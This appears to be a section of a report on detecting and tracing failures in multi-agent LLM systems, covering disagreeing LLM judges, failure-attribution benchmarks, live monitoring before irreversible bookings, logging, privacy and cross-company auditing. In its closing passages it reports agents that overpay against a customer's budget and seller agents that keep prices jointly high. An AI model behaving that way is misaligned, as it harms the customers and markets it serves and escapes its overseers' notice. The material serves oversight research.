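Judges also disagree about the causes of failures. In one run, the system replied that its tools couldn't determine which country a politician came from. The judge gpt-oss-120b labeled this an empty answer, while Gemini-2.5-Flash labeled it a wrong fact. Both judges had been given the same list of categories and the correct answer. If a company changes its judge, one kind of failure could seem to disappear and another to increase, even though its agents behave as before. The company could detect this by running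 both judges on the same old conversations.

### Finding the first faulty turn

The most visible mistake may come long after the one that caused it. In the invented business trip, the booking agent's choice of hotel resulted from another agent's guess about parking.

Researchers often test methods for tracing failures on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. It contains 184 failed runs, for which experts agreed on the agent responsible and the decisive step. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 runs come from automatically designed teams and 58 from the hand-built system Magentic-One. All 184 runs used GPT-4o.

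In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) had one model turn each record into a map that summarises what each stage received and produced. The map links a stage to an earlier one when the later stage reused something from it connected with the failure. A second agent starts from a suspicious stage and follows the links back. It moves the blame to an earlier stage only if the original record confirms that the later stage's output shows the error described in the link.

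With Claude Opus 5, this method found the exact step in 69 of the 125 automatically generated runs (55.2%), compared with 58 (46.4%) when the model read the plain record. It came within three steps in 84% of these runs, which would save a person much of the reading. On the hand-built system, it found the exact step in only 17 of 58 runs (29.3%).

The layout of the record can affect accuracy more than the choice of model. Bakish and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the generated runs from 20.6% to 48.4% just by grouping consecutive steps from the same agent. With their full method, Sonnet 4 reached 54.0%, almost the same as the much newer Opus 5.

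Tracing a failure to its source seems to be harder with several agents than with one. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) used Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, but left out the single-agent runs because methods already trace them almost perfectly. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted one error into each successful run and kept the runs that then failed, so they know where each failure began. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* found cues in the benchmark that give away the answer, which may make high scores easier to reach.

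These benchmarks also assume that someone has already identified the run as a failure and that an agent caused it. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs of tool-using agents and found that in 12 of them the agent's behaviour wasn't the cause. A method that must always name an agent would wrongly blame one in such cases.

Some failures have no single faulty turn. In the business trip example, one could blame either the agent that used an old review or the agent that turned "probably" into "yes". When sellers match each other's prices, every step may look like a reasonable response to the market. In such cases, a trace should list all the steps that contributed to the failure rather than only one.

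The judge that detects echoing also labels the first faulty message, and the reported average onset at turn 7.6 comes from those labels. The human reviewers recorded only whether a conversation contained echoing, so the onset figures are less certain than the echoing rates.

### Monitoring conversations as they happen

Finding a failure afterwards may be too late if the agents have already spent money. *CatchBench* (2026) distinguishes diagnosing a failure afterwards from predicting one live with a limit on false alarms, and notes that Who&When Pro covers only diagnosis. Because false alarms add up over a conversation, a detector that checks every turn and wrongly flags 1% of them interrupts nearly 10% of normal ten-turn conversations.

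It is usually better to check just before an action that is hard to reverse. In the hotel experiment, the software could run a check just before an agent makes the booking. But only the hotel's agent had the booking tool, so the customer's company would need its own control, such as approving the payment. With a specificity of 0.95 and one failure in 1,000, a check would delay about 57 normal bookings for each bad one it stopped. A short automatic question to the customer's agent, such as whether it accepts $160, would make these delays tolerable.

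Companies already have tools for recording what their agents do. Bakish and colleagues name LangSmith, Phoenix and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Observability, which organise records so that engineers can search them by component and action. But teams can keep good records without testing systematically. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of teams with agents in production used no formal benchmark and relied on comparing versions and on feedback from experts and users. User feedback is a weak way to detect failures between two agents, because the user may see only the result, such as a final booking.

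The sales experiments used about 100 model calls per conversation, so one more call to judge the result would add only about 1% to the number of calls, though the judge model would have to process the whole conversation. Tracing takes many more calls, so it makes sense to reserve it for confirmed failures. Detailed recording can slow a system down, and Ma and colleagues suggest recording only a sample of runs or adjusting the level of detail.

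Privacy limits what a company should keep and who should read it. A record of a medical check-up may contain a patient's blood pressure, and even a hotel booking includes a name, dates and a budget. The company can compute measures that need little computation on its own computers, keep only the scores for most conversations, and remove names from the rest before a judge or reviewer sees it. Removing too much can hide the failure, since a reviewer needs to see the budget to tell that the agent exceeded it.

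### When no one has the whole record

When agents belong to different companies, each company can usually see the messages between them, but only its own agent's instructions, reasoning and tool results. Either company could notice from the messages that the customer's agent is talking like a clerk. But only the customer's company knows that $160 is over budget, and only the hotel knows the lowest price it would have accepted, so neither can tell how the agents divided the possible gains.

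The companies could run the same detector and exchange only a conversation number and a verdict. If one side flags a booking, both could give the relevant parts of their records to an auditor. This would protect most private information, but it depends on both companies reporting honestly, and a hotel has little reason to report that a customer's agent paid too much.

Some harm appears only across many conversations, even within one company. Suppose a change to an agent makes customers pay $3 more per night on average, while prices normally vary by about $20. Nobody could see the increase in a single booking. Over 10,000 independent bookings, the uncertainty in the average is about $0.20, so the increase would stand out. To rule out other causes, such as a busy season, the company would still have to run the old and new versions side by side.

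Price matching between sellers is harder to detect because the evidence is spread across competitors. Each seller's record may show only that its agent looked at public prices and kept its own unchanged. A marketplace operator can see that all the prices stay well above competitive levels, but it may not know the sellers' costs. A regulator with the power to obtain those costs could compare them with the prices.
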